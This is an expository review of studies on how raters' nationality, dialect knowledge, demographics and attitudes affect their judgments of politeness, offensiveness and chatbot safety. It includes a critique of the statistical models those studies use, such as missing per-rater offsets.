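Word counts can also miss the features that matter most in a request. The blogger had previously argued that Americans find a restaurant order more polite without "please", and some British readers didn't accept that such an order could be polite. If the blogger is right, "please" makes an order more polite to British diners and slightly less polite to American ones. The clusters couldn't show this difference, because people say "please" to be polite rather than to describe politeness.

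### How listeners interpret "quite" and "very"

British and American raters could share the same idea of politeness and still disagree about how polite a sentence is because they interpret the sentence differently. "Quite" usually strengthens an adjective in American English but often weakens it in British English. A British reader may therefore find "Your talk was quite boring" milder, and so less rude, than an American reader would.

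*Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (Machino, Hofer and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on whether such differences come from the literal meanings of words or from norms of conversation. In the first, 23 people from the UK and 26 from the US read short dialogues. In one dialogue, Amy asks her friend Lisa for tips on baking bread, then tells her, "You've been very helpful." Participants marked on a slider how helpful Amy found the tips. The dialogues covered seven adjectives, such as "helpful", "boring" and "difficult", each with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very", "extremely" or no modifier. To measure the effect of each modifier, the researchers converted each person's ratings to z-scores and subtracted the rating for the plain sentence from the rating for the modified one.

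Both groups ranked the five modifiers in the same order, from "slightly" up to "extremely", but "quite" added 0.28 standard deviations less for British participants than for Americans, and "very" added 0.28 more. Individually, these two results are weak evidence (p = .023 and p = .032, with five words tested). A joint test of whether the modifiers' effects differed by country gave stronger evidence (p = .006). British participants read "quite" as weaker only with negative adjectives such as "boring".

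In the second experiment, a narrator said the words instead of Amy: "The tips are very helpful, and Amy thanks Lisa for it." A narrator has no listener to please, so a difference caused by norms of conversation should disappear, while a difference caused by literal meaning should remain. Among 39 participants, the difference for "very" disappeared and the difference for "quite" remained.

This separation is imperfect, as Machino and colleagues acknowledge. If only politeness had changed, modifiers should have had a stronger effect in the narrator version, because readers would have no reason to discount them as courtesy. If anything, the effect was weaker, though not significantly so. This may be because listeners infer something from the effort a speaker makes to add a word, and this inference doesn't apply to a narrator.

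In the third experiment, forty participants read the original dialogues and rated how polite Amy was being. They rated weakened praise, such as "kind of helpful", as less polite than plain praise, and the British and American ratings were highly correlated. These ratings helped to predict how people had interpreted the sentences in the first experiment. But once the analysis took account of the modifier and adjective in each sentence, using each country's own politeness ratings did not significantly improve the predictions (p = .60). This result does not support the idea that differing politeness norms explain the differences over "quite" and "very", but with samples this small, it is only weak evidence that those norms play no role.

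### A model of the listener

To estimate how much each factor contributes, Machino and colleagues built a mathematical model of a listener who reasons about why a speaker chose certain words. It starts with an imaginary literal listener. Each modifier covers a range of the scale between two cutoffs, and the literal listener assumes that the true value s (how helpful Amy found the tips, for example) lies in the range covered by the words w:

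P₀(s | w) ∝ [w](s) · P(s)

Here [w](s) is 1 inside the range and close to 0 outside it, and P(s) is how likely each value was beforehand. The speaker prefers words that are informative, kind and short:

U(w | s) = φᵢ · ln P₀(s | w) + φₛ · K(w) − C(w)

K(w) is the kindness of the words, which the researchers took from the politeness ratings in the third experiment. C(w) is the cost of adding a modifier, and φᵢ and φₛ are the weights on being informative and being kind. The speaker chooses words with a probability proportional to exp(U), and the real listener works backwards from that choice:

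P₁(s | w) ∝ P(w | s) · P(s)

Two listeners can understand every word identically and still interpret a sentence differently. In a simplified example, the tips are equally likely to be good or great, "helpful" fits both, and "very helpful" fits only great tips. The example sets φᵢ to 1 and leaves out kindness.

If saying "very" takes no effort, a speaker who found the tips great will say "very helpful" with probability 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67. A listener who hears plain "helpful" will therefore suspect that the tips were only good, and will put the chance that they were great at 0.33 / (0.33 + 1) = 0.25. If the effort is set at 1, the speaker will say "very helpful" with probability 0.42, and the listener's estimate after plain "helpful" will rise to 0.37, because the listener doesn't expect people to bother with "very".

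The full model has 15 adjustable numbers: 12 cutoffs, φᵢ, φₛ and the cost. The researchers fitted several versions to data from the first experiment, allowing different numbers to vary between the two countries, and compared them using two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. Both measure how badly a model predicts the data and add a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower values are better. The penalty per number is 2 for AIC and about 8 here for BIC, whose penalty grows with the amount of data.

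| What can differ between the UK and the US | Adjustable numbers | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| Weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| Cost and weight on being informative | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| Cutoffs for "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| Cutoffs for "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| All cutoffs | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| Everything | 30 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

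The version in which everything differs between the countries has the best AIC. Machino and colleagues treat it as the best-fitting model and conclude that both literal meanings and habits of conversation vary between the countries. The version in which only "quite" differs has the best BIC, and letting everything differ gives a worse BIC than assuming no difference at all (22,631 against 22,622). Letting everything differ, rather than only "quite", adds 13 parameters and improves the fit by about 64 points. The penalty for those parameters is 26 points under AIC and about 106 under BIC.

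The safest conclusion, supported by both criteria, is that British and American listeners interpret at least one of these modifiers differently. The model comparison doesn't clearly identify which one, because "very" scores within four points of "quite" on both criteria, and no version let only those two words differ. The narrator experiment gives stronger evidence for "quite". Differences in cost and informativeness also score better on both criteria than no difference, so habits of conversation may matter too, but no version in the table combines them with a difference in "quite" alone. The model also has no term for individual participants, so a few with unusual readings could make the countries look more different than they are.

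Letting the weight of kindness vary between countries did not improve the model's fit, and removing kindness altogether made the fit only slightly worse. Machino and colleagues suggest that their politeness ratings may be a poor measure of kindness, or that a single value per country hides differences between regions and classes.

### From words to ratings

Studies of the word "polite" can suggest which features to examine in ratings. The work of Ide's group and Kato gives some reason to expect that the friendliness of a chatbot reply opening with "Great question!" would raise Americans' ratings for "polite" more than Japanese raters' ratings of a Japanese version for *teineina*. Machino and colleagues' results suggest checking whether British and American raters agree on how harsh "quite" makes a criticism.

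None of these participants rated a chatbot's replies, however, and Kato accepts that answers to a questionnaire don't necessarily predict what people do. The students Fukushima and Sifianou surveyed thought politeness was mainly about actions other than speech, so some of what they had in mind could never appear in a written reply. Someone who rates a reply also has to weigh its friendliness against its formality, its length and whatever else they notice. A questionnaire can show that friendliness is part of what Americans mean by "polite", but not how much formality would make up for a lack of friendliness. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues could estimate how much each cue counted because their US raters scored thousands of actual requests.

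## Rating experiments within one country

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2013) had one pool of 219 US raters score requests from Wikipedia and another of 212 score requests from Stack Exchange. On both sites, the five raters of a request seldom all agreed unless it was very polite or very rude. On Stack Exchange, all five chose the same side of the politeness slider for 46% of requests in the most polite quarter and 37% in the least polite quarter, but for only 6% and 4% in the two middle quarters.

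The Wikipedia ratings also varied with wording. Requests with "please" in mid-sentence, such as "Could you please say more", averaged 0.49 on a scale where a typical request scored 0, while requests that opened with "please" averaged −0.30. Requests with "could" or "would" averaged 0.47, and those with "can" or "will" averaged only 0.09. These figures are averages across all raters, so they can hide differences between groups. If half the raters had added 0.98 for a mid-sentence "please" and the other half had added nothing, the average would still be 0.49. Researchers need to know who the raters are to find out whether they divide into groups like these.

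### Emails rated by a cross-section of Americans

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected that information. They recruited people through Prolific, an online service for research participants, in proportions that matched the US population on sex, age and race. Their dataset, POPQUORN, covers four tasks, including ratings of politeness and offensiveness.

For the politeness task, 506 people rated 3,718 emails. The archives of the energy company Enron supplied 1,372 of them, and the other 2,346 were versions that another group of participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Each rater read 50 emails, imagined that a colleague had sent them, and scored each from 1 ("not polite at all") to 5 ("very polite"). The 25,042 ratings had an alpha of 0.43. The originals scored 2.8 on average and the rewritten emails 3.6, so the raters broadly recognised the intended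 increase in politeness.

Pei and Jurgens then compared groups of raters. Black raters scored the same emails 0.19 points higher than Asian raters. People with a college degree scored them 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school education, and women scored them 0.04 points lower than men. Every age group above 25 gave higher scores than the youngest raters. Pei and Jurgens suggest that education may matter because it is linked to social status, which could affect how people see a colleague's message. None of these gaps is large. The gap between Black and Asian raters is about a quarter of the 0.8 points that separated the rewritten emails from the originals.

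For the offensiveness task, a different group of 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments, again from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings in total. Agreement was lower, with an alpha of 0.29. Black raters scored the comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian raters did, and Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points less offensive. Men and women did not differ significantly.

Black raters found emails more polite and comments more offensive than Asian raters did, by almost the same amount. A slight tendency among Black raters to pick higher numbers would produce both results, even if the two groups understood "polite" and "offensive" in the same way. Pei and Jurgens instead treat such gaps as real differences in judgment.

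Pei and Jurgens also compared each racial group's average ratings with scores the same comments had received in an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters but about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They inferred that the earlier raters were probably mostly White, and that a classifier trained on such scores could misjudge what other groups find offensive.

The low correlations for Black and Asian raters could result from how few of them there were. According to Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, 197 of the 262 raters were White. A typical comment therefore had six or seven ratings from White people and about two from everyone else. An average of several ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so it correlates more strongly with almost any other measure. If alpha is treated as the correlation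 between two raters, replacing an average of 6.5 ratings with a single rating should lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42, even if people of all races judge offensiveness identically. The low correlations are therefore very weak evidence that Black and Asian raters see offensiveness differently.

### Why each rater needs an offset

The group comparisons in POPQUORN come from a multilevel model. In full, such a model splits each rating into five parts:

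rating = μ + g + u + v + e

Here μ is the overall average and g is the effect of belonging to a group. The item offset, u, is how much more or less polite this email seems than the average email. The rater offset, v, is how generous or strict this person usually is, and e is whatever remains. Pei and Jurgens included the item offset, so their comparisons account for different people having rated different emails, but they left out the rater offset.

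Suppose Meg and Owen rate the same 50 emails, and Owen's scores average half a point lower. This is good evidence that Owen is stricter than Meg, but almost no evidence that men are stricter than women, because it involves only one man and one woman. A model without rater offsets can't make this distinction, and treats the 100 ratings as if they came from 100 different people.

The size of the error is easy to calculate. Suppose a group has J raters who each judge n items. Call the variance of the rater offsets V and the variance of the remainder E. The uncertainty in the group's average, expressed as a variance, is:

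V / J + E / (J · n)

Only more raters can reduce the first term. A model without rater offsets lumps V and E together and divides both by the total number of ratings, which gives (V + E) / (J · n). The true variance is larger than this by a factor of:

1 + (n − 1) · ρ, where ρ = V / (V + E)

ρ is the share of the leftover variation that comes from raters' lasting habits. With 50 items per rater, even a ρ of 0.1 makes the true variance of an estimate 5.9 times the model's value. The standard error, roughly how far an estimate typically misses by chance, is the square root of that variance, so it would be 2.4 times as large.

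Maurer and colleagues tested this on the offensiveness ratings by refitting the original model with and without a rater offset, changing nothing else. Adding the offset barely changed the estimated group differences, but the standard errors grew about 3.6-fold, which implies a ρ of about 0.24. For example, the gap between Black and Asian raters stayed near 0.18 points, while its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 and its p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. Of the model's 16 comparisons between groups, 14 were statistically significant without the offset and none were with it.

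This doesn't show that the groups agree, because the study had too few raters, even though it collected many ratings. With the offset included, the data are consistent with anything from Black raters scoring comments 0.5 points higher than Asian raters to Black raters scoring them slightly lower.

Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, took 1,000 ratings from each of the two POPQUORN tasks and compared groups with chi-squared tests that did not account for differences between individual raters or texts. In their offensiveness sample, men gave higher ratings than women (1.77 against 1.58, p = 0.01), but the full dataset shows no such difference. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) included rater offsets, and an apparent effect of the raters' gender on sexism labels disappeared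 after a correction for the number of tests.

### What is left of the politeness gaps

Maurer and colleagues did not refit the politeness ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed them along with nine other sets of ratings and found that the raters' recorded traits accounted for 1.4% of the variance in politeness. They tried adding an offset for each rater, found that the estimated effects were very similar, and dropped it. In the offensiveness data, the offset also barely changed the estimates, but it did change the standard errors. Hu and Collier don't report standard errors for the version with the offset.

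As a rough check based on the published figures, the table shows five of Pei and Jurgens's comparisons with each standard error multiplied by 3.56. This multiplier assumes that politeness raters differed in strictness as much as offensiveness raters did.

| Comparison | Difference in politeness rating | Published standard error | Enlarged standard error | New p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
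| Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | +0.305 | 0.030 | 0.106 | 0.004 |
| College and high school | −0.145 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| Graduate degree and high school | −0.135 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.055 |
| Black and Asian raters | +0.192 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.09 |
| Women and men | −0.042 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.38 |

On this estimate, the differences by age and college education hold up best, the gap between Black and Asian raters becomes doubtful, and the gap between women and men is no longer significant. The gender gap would lose significance if ρ were just 0.03, while the college gap would remain significant until ρ reached about 0.45. However, the model includes 16 comparisons, and none would be significant after a strict correction for that number.

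The age results also look suspicious. Compared with the youngest raters, people aged 25–29 scored emails 0.29 points higher, people aged 30–34 only 0.08 points higher, and people aged 45–54 about 0.30 points higher. It is hard to see why politeness standards would relax in people's late twenties, tighten at 30 and then relax again. With about 50 people in each age group, a few generous raters could easily cause such jumps.

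A better study would not have to cost more. If ρ is 0.24, recruiting five times as many people and giving each of them ten emails instead of 50 would halve the standard errors with the same number of ratings.

The gaps in the table, even if all real, don't show that two groups mean different things by "polite", because the model adds the same amount, g, to all of a group's ratings, whatever the email contains. A constant shift could reflect a threshold difference or just a habit of using higher numbers. Detecting a weighting difference requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of a feature such as an apology vary with the rater's group.

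### Older raters and hateful words

For their main analysis of the offensiveness ratings, Maurer and colleagues measured 327 features of each comment, from sentence length to the number of insults, and reduced these to 113 that didn't overlap much. Their final model has 455 effects, covering text features, rater traits and interactions between the two. For seven of these effects, a 90% interval around the estimate excluded zero. Five of the seven were text features, such as hateful words, negative sentiment and mentions of nationalities or religious groups, and none was a rater trait on its own.

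The other two were interactions, one between age and hateful words, as described earlier, and one between the rater's gender and the number of people named in a comment.

The method is designed to pull small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could hide a modest difference between groups. The simpler refit did not do this, and it also showed no significant differences between groups.

The age result looks like a difference in how raters weigh what they read, but it could also be a difference in how they understand it. Pei and Jurgens suggested that older people may be less used to how Reddit users write, and someone who takes a joking insult literally will find it more offensive.

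The interaction may also be less certain than it seems. Individual raters presumably differ in how strongly they react to hateful words, just as they differ in general strictness. A model can allow for this by giving each rater their own slope, here a personal weight on hateful words. Maurer and colleagues left these slopes out because they required too much computation. Omitting slopes causes the same kind of problem for an interaction as omitting offsets does for a group average. A few older people who strongly dislike hateful words could make it look as though older people in general do.

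In a separate dataset of hate speech ratings, Maurer and colleagues again found no surviving rater traits, but age and political ideology interacted. Older conservatives tended to give lower hate ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals tended to give higher ratings than younger liberals. A researcher who looked only at age could miss both patterns, because they partly cancel out.

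Another interaction in that dataset suggested that Hindu raters found comments with a lot of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters less hateful. Maurer and colleagues looked at the comments and concluded that this apparent difference in weighting arose because more Hindu raters had happened to receive those comments.

### Telling raters about dialect

None of these analyses recorded whether raters knew the dialect of the text they rated. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with African American English. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" could mislead a rater unfamiliar with the dialect, because to its speakers it can simply mean "I saw him yesterday".

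The first analysis used two existing collections of tweets labelled by online workers. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. In a collection of about 25,000 tweets, this probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". In the other, of about 100,000 tweets, its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35.

These correlations don't prove that the raters misjudged the dialect. The smaller collection came from a search that started with a list of hate speech terms, so its tweets in African American English may not be typical of the dialect. In the larger collection, much of the correlation with "hateful" depended on one slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. When Sap and colleagues excluded tweets containing it, the correlation fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlations with "offensive" and "abusive" did not depend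 on any one word in this way.

The experiment mentioned earlier is more informative, because it varied what raters knew while keeping the tweets the same. One group saw only the tweet, another saw the tweet and its likely dialect, and another saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Five people in each condition judged each of the 1,351 tweets. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

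| What raters saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced the ratings for "offensive to anyone". For "offensive to you", only the information about race had a significant effect. The three conditions had 110, 143 and 81 raters, and the paper doesn't say whether its tests account for differences between individuals, so the results are less certain than they look. Still, the drop for "offensive to anyone" is probably too large to be explained entirely by chance differences in how strict the raters were.

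The drop may have occurred because raters understood the tweets better, gave certain words less weight, or both. Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions in both of the lower rows told raters that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave the suffix "-ass" as an example of something "considered harmless in African American English". A rater who already understood "his ass" could respond by giving the word less weight.

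The raters may also have used a more lenient threshold. About three quarters of them were White, and Sap and colleagues note that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may adjust their answers.

A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. One group would see a plain paraphrase, such as "I saw him yesterday", with no mention of race, dialect or harmless words. Another would see the note about harmless words but no paraphrase. If the paraphrase alone lowered the ratings as much as the full instructions did, the original disagreement was mostly about what the text meant.

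### What raters believe

Two people of the same race and age can hold very different views about racism or swearing. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but nothing else likely to offend. The researchers also measured the raters' attitudes directly, using questionnaires about their politics, attachment to tradition, beliefs about race and views on free speech.

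Several attitudes had opposite effects on different kinds of post. The table shows correlations with ratings of offensiveness.

| Rater's attitude | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Belief in one "correct" English | −0.15 | +0.11 |

Conservative raters seem to weight the features of a post differently, counting swearing more heavily towards "offensive" and racial prejudice less heavily. A higher threshold for calling posts offensive can't easily explain this pattern, because it would have lowered their ratings of both kinds of post.

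Raters may also have disagreed about the anti-Black posts partly because they interpreted them differently. One post reads, "Where is white history month?" Some raters might take this as a complaint about Black people and others as a sincere question. The strongest predictor of low offensiveness ratings for these posts was a scale of racist beliefs (r = −0.51). The scale includes denial that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies that inequality may well see nothing hostile in the question.

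The missing rater offset is not a problem in this study because Sap and colleagues averaged each person's ratings for each kind of post, so the 641 data points represent 641 people. The study's weakness is its small number of posts, since five examples may not represent anti-Black posts in general. A companion study used more posts (571) but fewer raters (173), with an offset for each rater. It also found that people who scored high on racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive.

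The results for African American English are less clear. In the study of 15 posts, raters with more racist beliefs rated posts in this dialect as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, explaining less than 1% of the variance. No attitude was significantly related to how offensive people found these posts. In the larger set of posts, conservative and traditionalist raters rated African American English as more offensive, but some of those posts also contained swearing, which the same raters tended to dislike in any dialect.

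Sap and colleagues expected White raters to find these posts more offensive than Black raters did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that White raters misread the dialect, because race is a rough guide to who understands it. Many people who aren't Black use African American English online, and attitudes to it vary among Black Americans. Testing raters' comprehension would be a better way to detect differences in how they read the posts.

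### Members of the group and outsiders

Members of a community often have the most relevant experience for judging hostile posts about it. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared ingroup raters, who belong to the community a text addresses or is about, with outgroup raters, who don't. The posts were about Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people and about women. The researchers took 2,520 machine-written posts from an existing dataset and made another 4,302 items by adding invented comments around posts. Three ingroup and three outgroup raters scored each item from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. In all, 828 US residents took part.

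The ingroup and outgroup labels differed for 27.5% of posts, but this overall figure is little evidence that membership matters. The alphas for the eight target groups averaged 0.36, and 40% of items were toxic. With agreement that low, two random sets of three raters from the same population would give different labels to roughly 23% to 27% of posts, depending on how each set's ratings are combined.

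The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because random noise should produce errors in both directions about equally often. Suvarna and colleagues say that outsiders "missed" harm when they labelled a post harmless and the ingroup labelled it toxic, and "amplified" harm in the opposite case. Outsiders missed harm more often than they amplified it in posts about Asian people, but amplified it more often in posts about women and about Black, Jewish and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two were closer to balanced.

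Suvarna and colleagues report that ingroup and outgroup ratings differed significantly (p < 0.01), but their test compares individual ratings. Each person gave nearly 50 ratings on average, about as many as in POPQUORN, so the same caution applies. A few unusually strict or lenient ingroup raters could affect the result for a whole community.

If the pattern is real, general strictness can't explain it, since outsiders were too harsh about some targets and too lenient about others. They might set a different threshold for each target, for instance by being especially careful about groups whose mistreatment gets a lot of public attention. Suvarna and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the amplified harm. Outsiders might also miss references that insiders recognise, which would be a difference in how they read the text.

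Raters judged whether a post would be toxic to the target group, and this wording may explain some of the disagreement. A Jewish rater could judge a post about Jews by their own reaction, while other raters had to predict how Jewish people would react. Those raters could share the ingroup's idea of toxicity and still guess wrong. In the 2019 tweet experiment, the same people called more tweets offensive to anyone than offensive to themselves. Asking outsiders about their own reaction as well as the target group's would show how much of the disagreement comes from wrong predictions.

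The invented comments partly test whether insiders and outsiders disagree because they imagine different situations behind a post. If they do, showing everyone the same conversation should reduce disagreement. Disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six targets, mostly because outsiders missed more harm. Raters saw the posts without comments first, so some may have stuck to their first impression.

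## Rating experiments across countries

All the raters in the POPQUORN, *Annotators with Attitudes* and *ModelCitizens* experiments lived in the United States. Researchers who compare countries face the same noise and the same differences in strictness. They also usually give everyone English texts, including people whose first language is Arabic or Vietnamese, which further complicates the comparison.

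### "Offensive" in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the widest of these comparisons, had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person saw 40 items, including five plainly harmless ones that served as an attention check. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Raters also received a warning that offensiveness might depend on context they couldn't see (the warning appears in a 2023 preprint of *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*). Half of the raters also got a definition of "extremely offensive", but the regional differences remained even among them.

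*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the published version of that companion paper, reports the highest average ratings in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and the lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). The scale started at 0. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, but the largest gap, 0.39 points, was less than a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

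Judging from those last two figures, a country typically lies about twice as far from its region's average as the region lies from the overall average. China, for example, averaged below 0.6, well under the rest of the Sinosphere. The regional averages therefore depend heavily on which two to four countries represent each region. The main significance test has 7,515 degrees of freedom, so it assumes roughly that many independent observations. With only 21 countries, it probably makes the regional differences look more certain than they are. A single country can also change a result. Cultural similarity to the United States had no significant relationship with ratings (p = .18) until the researchers removed China, after which it predicted lower ratings (p = .005).

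Raters from the same region agreed with one another only slightly more than with raters from other regions. The difference was largest for sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 among raters from the region and 0.10 between them and all other raters, on a scale like alpha's. These values are low partly because the researchers picked half of the comments for being likely to cause disagreement.

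As in POPQUORN, a higher average could reflect a lower threshold or just a habit of choosing higher numbers. Individual comments look more promising as evidence of different weights, although chance can also split the regions. One commenter asked whether growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes "God's law". Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions found this offensive, while majorities in the other four did not. Raters agreed so little here that the majority among about three people is close to random, and among thousands of comments some will split four regions against four.

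### Moral values behind the averages

Davani and colleagues also gave every rater a questionnaire of 36 moral statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." They used the answers to score each rater from 1 to 5 on six values. They then tested whether regions rate offensiveness differently partly because they differ in these values. The results supported this explanation for two values, Care (concern about physical and emotional harm to others) and Purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination).

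Differences in Care and Purity explain only a small part of the regional gaps in offensiveness ratings. Raters who scored one point higher on Care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. At that rate, the Arab region and Oceania would have to differ by 2.8 points on Care to produce the gap between their ratings, but regions differed relatively little on Care. Purity varied much more between regions, but each extra point was associated with an increase of only 0.05 points in offensiveness ratings.

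Some of the link may also come from how people use scales, since a person who tends to pick high numbers will do so both on the questionnaire and when rating the comments. This can't explain the whole link, because it should have affected all six values and only two passed the test.

Davani and colleagues conclude that people's own moral values matter far more than where they live. The variance shares support the broader point that individuals differ more than countries do, but the comparison of moral scores is weaker evidence. The estimated effect of a country's average Care score was larger than the individual effect (0.27 against 0.14) but not significant (p = .087). With 21 countries, even a substantial effect could easily fail to reach significance.

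It is also unclear whether Care changes raters' weights or their thresholds. If Care makes raters count insults more heavily, it should raise ratings of insults more than ratings of swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. Davani and colleagues collected data that could test this but left analysis of the comments' content for later research.

### "Unsafe" replies from a chatbot

Companies that build chatbots more often ask whether a reply is safe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something bad. They recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States. For each of 990 conversations, 60 to 70 of these raters judged the chatbot's last reply. A separate group of 123 US raters judged another 350 conversations.

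The researchers derived each rater's overall safety rating from answers to more specific questions. In the set with Indian raters, each person answered 24 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the overall rating was "unsafe".

This rule can turn a small difference in strictness into a large difference in ratings. Suppose raters in one country say "yes" to each question 1% of the time and raters in another say it 2% of the time, independently of their other answers. The first group would call 21% of conversations unsafe and the second 38%. The rule can also hide disagreement. If Meg objects to a reply's politics and Owen objects to its medical claims, both ratings come out as "unsafe".

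A large number of raters makes the majority label more reliable, even if the raters remain divided. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Of 96 US raters, 61 called the reply unsafe. A random sample of three of these raters would have a "safe" majority about 30% of the time. The chance falls to 26% with five raters and about 8% with 25. However many raters are added, about a third of this population would still disagree with the label.

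That label would also depend on who the raters were. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2024) report in *Intersectionality in AI Safety* that 70% of the Black raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The example is vivid, but they chose it from a large collection, and it involves only 23 Black and 25 White raters.

Homan and colleagues analysed all 1,340 conversations using a multilevel model with offsets for raters and conversations. They were looking for intersectional effects, where the effect of one trait, such as gender, depends on another, such as ethnicity. In their model, South Asian women appeared especially likely to report a reply as unsafe, but the 95% interval for this extra effect includes zero (−0.07 to 1.08). There is stronger evidence that East Asian women were less likely to do so (−1.46 to −0.13). The intersectional models predicted ratings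 about as well as models without such effects.

The study provides little evidence about India as a country because Homan and colleagues merged nationality into ethnicity, and their South Asian group consists of 92 raters from India and five from the US. They also mention that the conversations on which South Asian women differed most from other raters included some for which these women may have lacked the cultural context. At least part of the difference may therefore come from how they understood the conversations.

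### Nigerian and Indian raters relabel a dataset

In *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) asked raters to explain their answers, which makes differences in interpretation easier to detect. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled 1,095 short English exchanges with chatbots from DiaSafety, a dataset first labelled by Western raters. They were instructed to label a reply "unsafe" if it was toxic, agreed with a toxic prompt, or gave advice that should come from a professional, and they gave a reason for each label in up to 150 characters.

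The original dataset labels 46% of the exchanges unsafe. The new labels put the figure at 88%.

| Type of exchange | Unsafe in the original labels | Unsafe in the new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biased opinion | 44% | 99% |
| Offending the user | 55% | 96% |
| Ignoring a risk | 49% | 89% |
| Advice reserved for professionals | 36% | 81% |
| Agreeing with a toxic prompt | 49% | 80% |

Of the 594 exchanges originally labelled "safe", 475 became "unsafe", while only 17 of the 501 originally labelled "unsafe" became "safe". Either a lower threshold for "unsafe" or counting additional features as unsafe would produce this pattern.

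The raters' reasons suggest that they considered additional features of a reply. They often marked a reply unsafe, even if it was inoffensive, because the chatbot hadn't objected to something vulgar or prejudiced in the user's message, and they treated that silence as agreement. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that some cultures approve of people who confront bad behaviour and think less of those who tactfully ignore it. If so, the two groups of raters weight the same feature differently, because the original raters presumably gave the chatbot's silence little or no weight.

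Ajayi and colleagues also think that the raters sometimes missed sarcasm. In their example, a user asks who else is biologically human but supposedly doesn't deserve the right to life, and the chatbot answers, "Pregnant women according to anti abortion advocates." All six raters called this unsafe. But one of the Nigerian raters explained that the "sarcastic response can upset people", so at least that rater recognized the sarcasm and still objected.

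However, culture may not be the main reason for the jump from 46% to 88%. Classifiers assigned the original labels in two of the five categories, and people checked 200 samples. One of those two categories was professional advice, where the old and new labels disagreed most often. In one exchange, a chatbot says it isn't sure whether steroids are necessary for a type of pneumonia, but warns that the user's blood pressure "will skyrocket" without them. A rater from any country who took the guidelines literally would call this unsafe.

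The researchers also counted an exchange as unsafe if as few as three of the six raters said so. This rule inflates the total, but it can't account for most of the increase, because majorities in both countries independently called 73% of the exchanges unsafe. A bigger problem is that no Western raters repeated the task with the same guidelines and training. The Nigerian and Indian labels matched each other better than either matched the originals, which could reflect similar cultures or the shared instructions. Three volunteers also reveal little about a country. The Nigerian raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.19, on a scale like alpha's), while the Indian raters reached 0.42.

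### "Appropriate" for Arabic speakers

Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, avoided relying on English texts by having native Arabic speakers judge Arabic replies. They collected 1,623 questions on subjects such as religion, family and gender roles, and had six AI models answer each one. Raters from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria scored the replies from 1 (strongly culturally inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) for an Arabic-speaking audience. Three people rated each reply, and each wrote a justification for their score.

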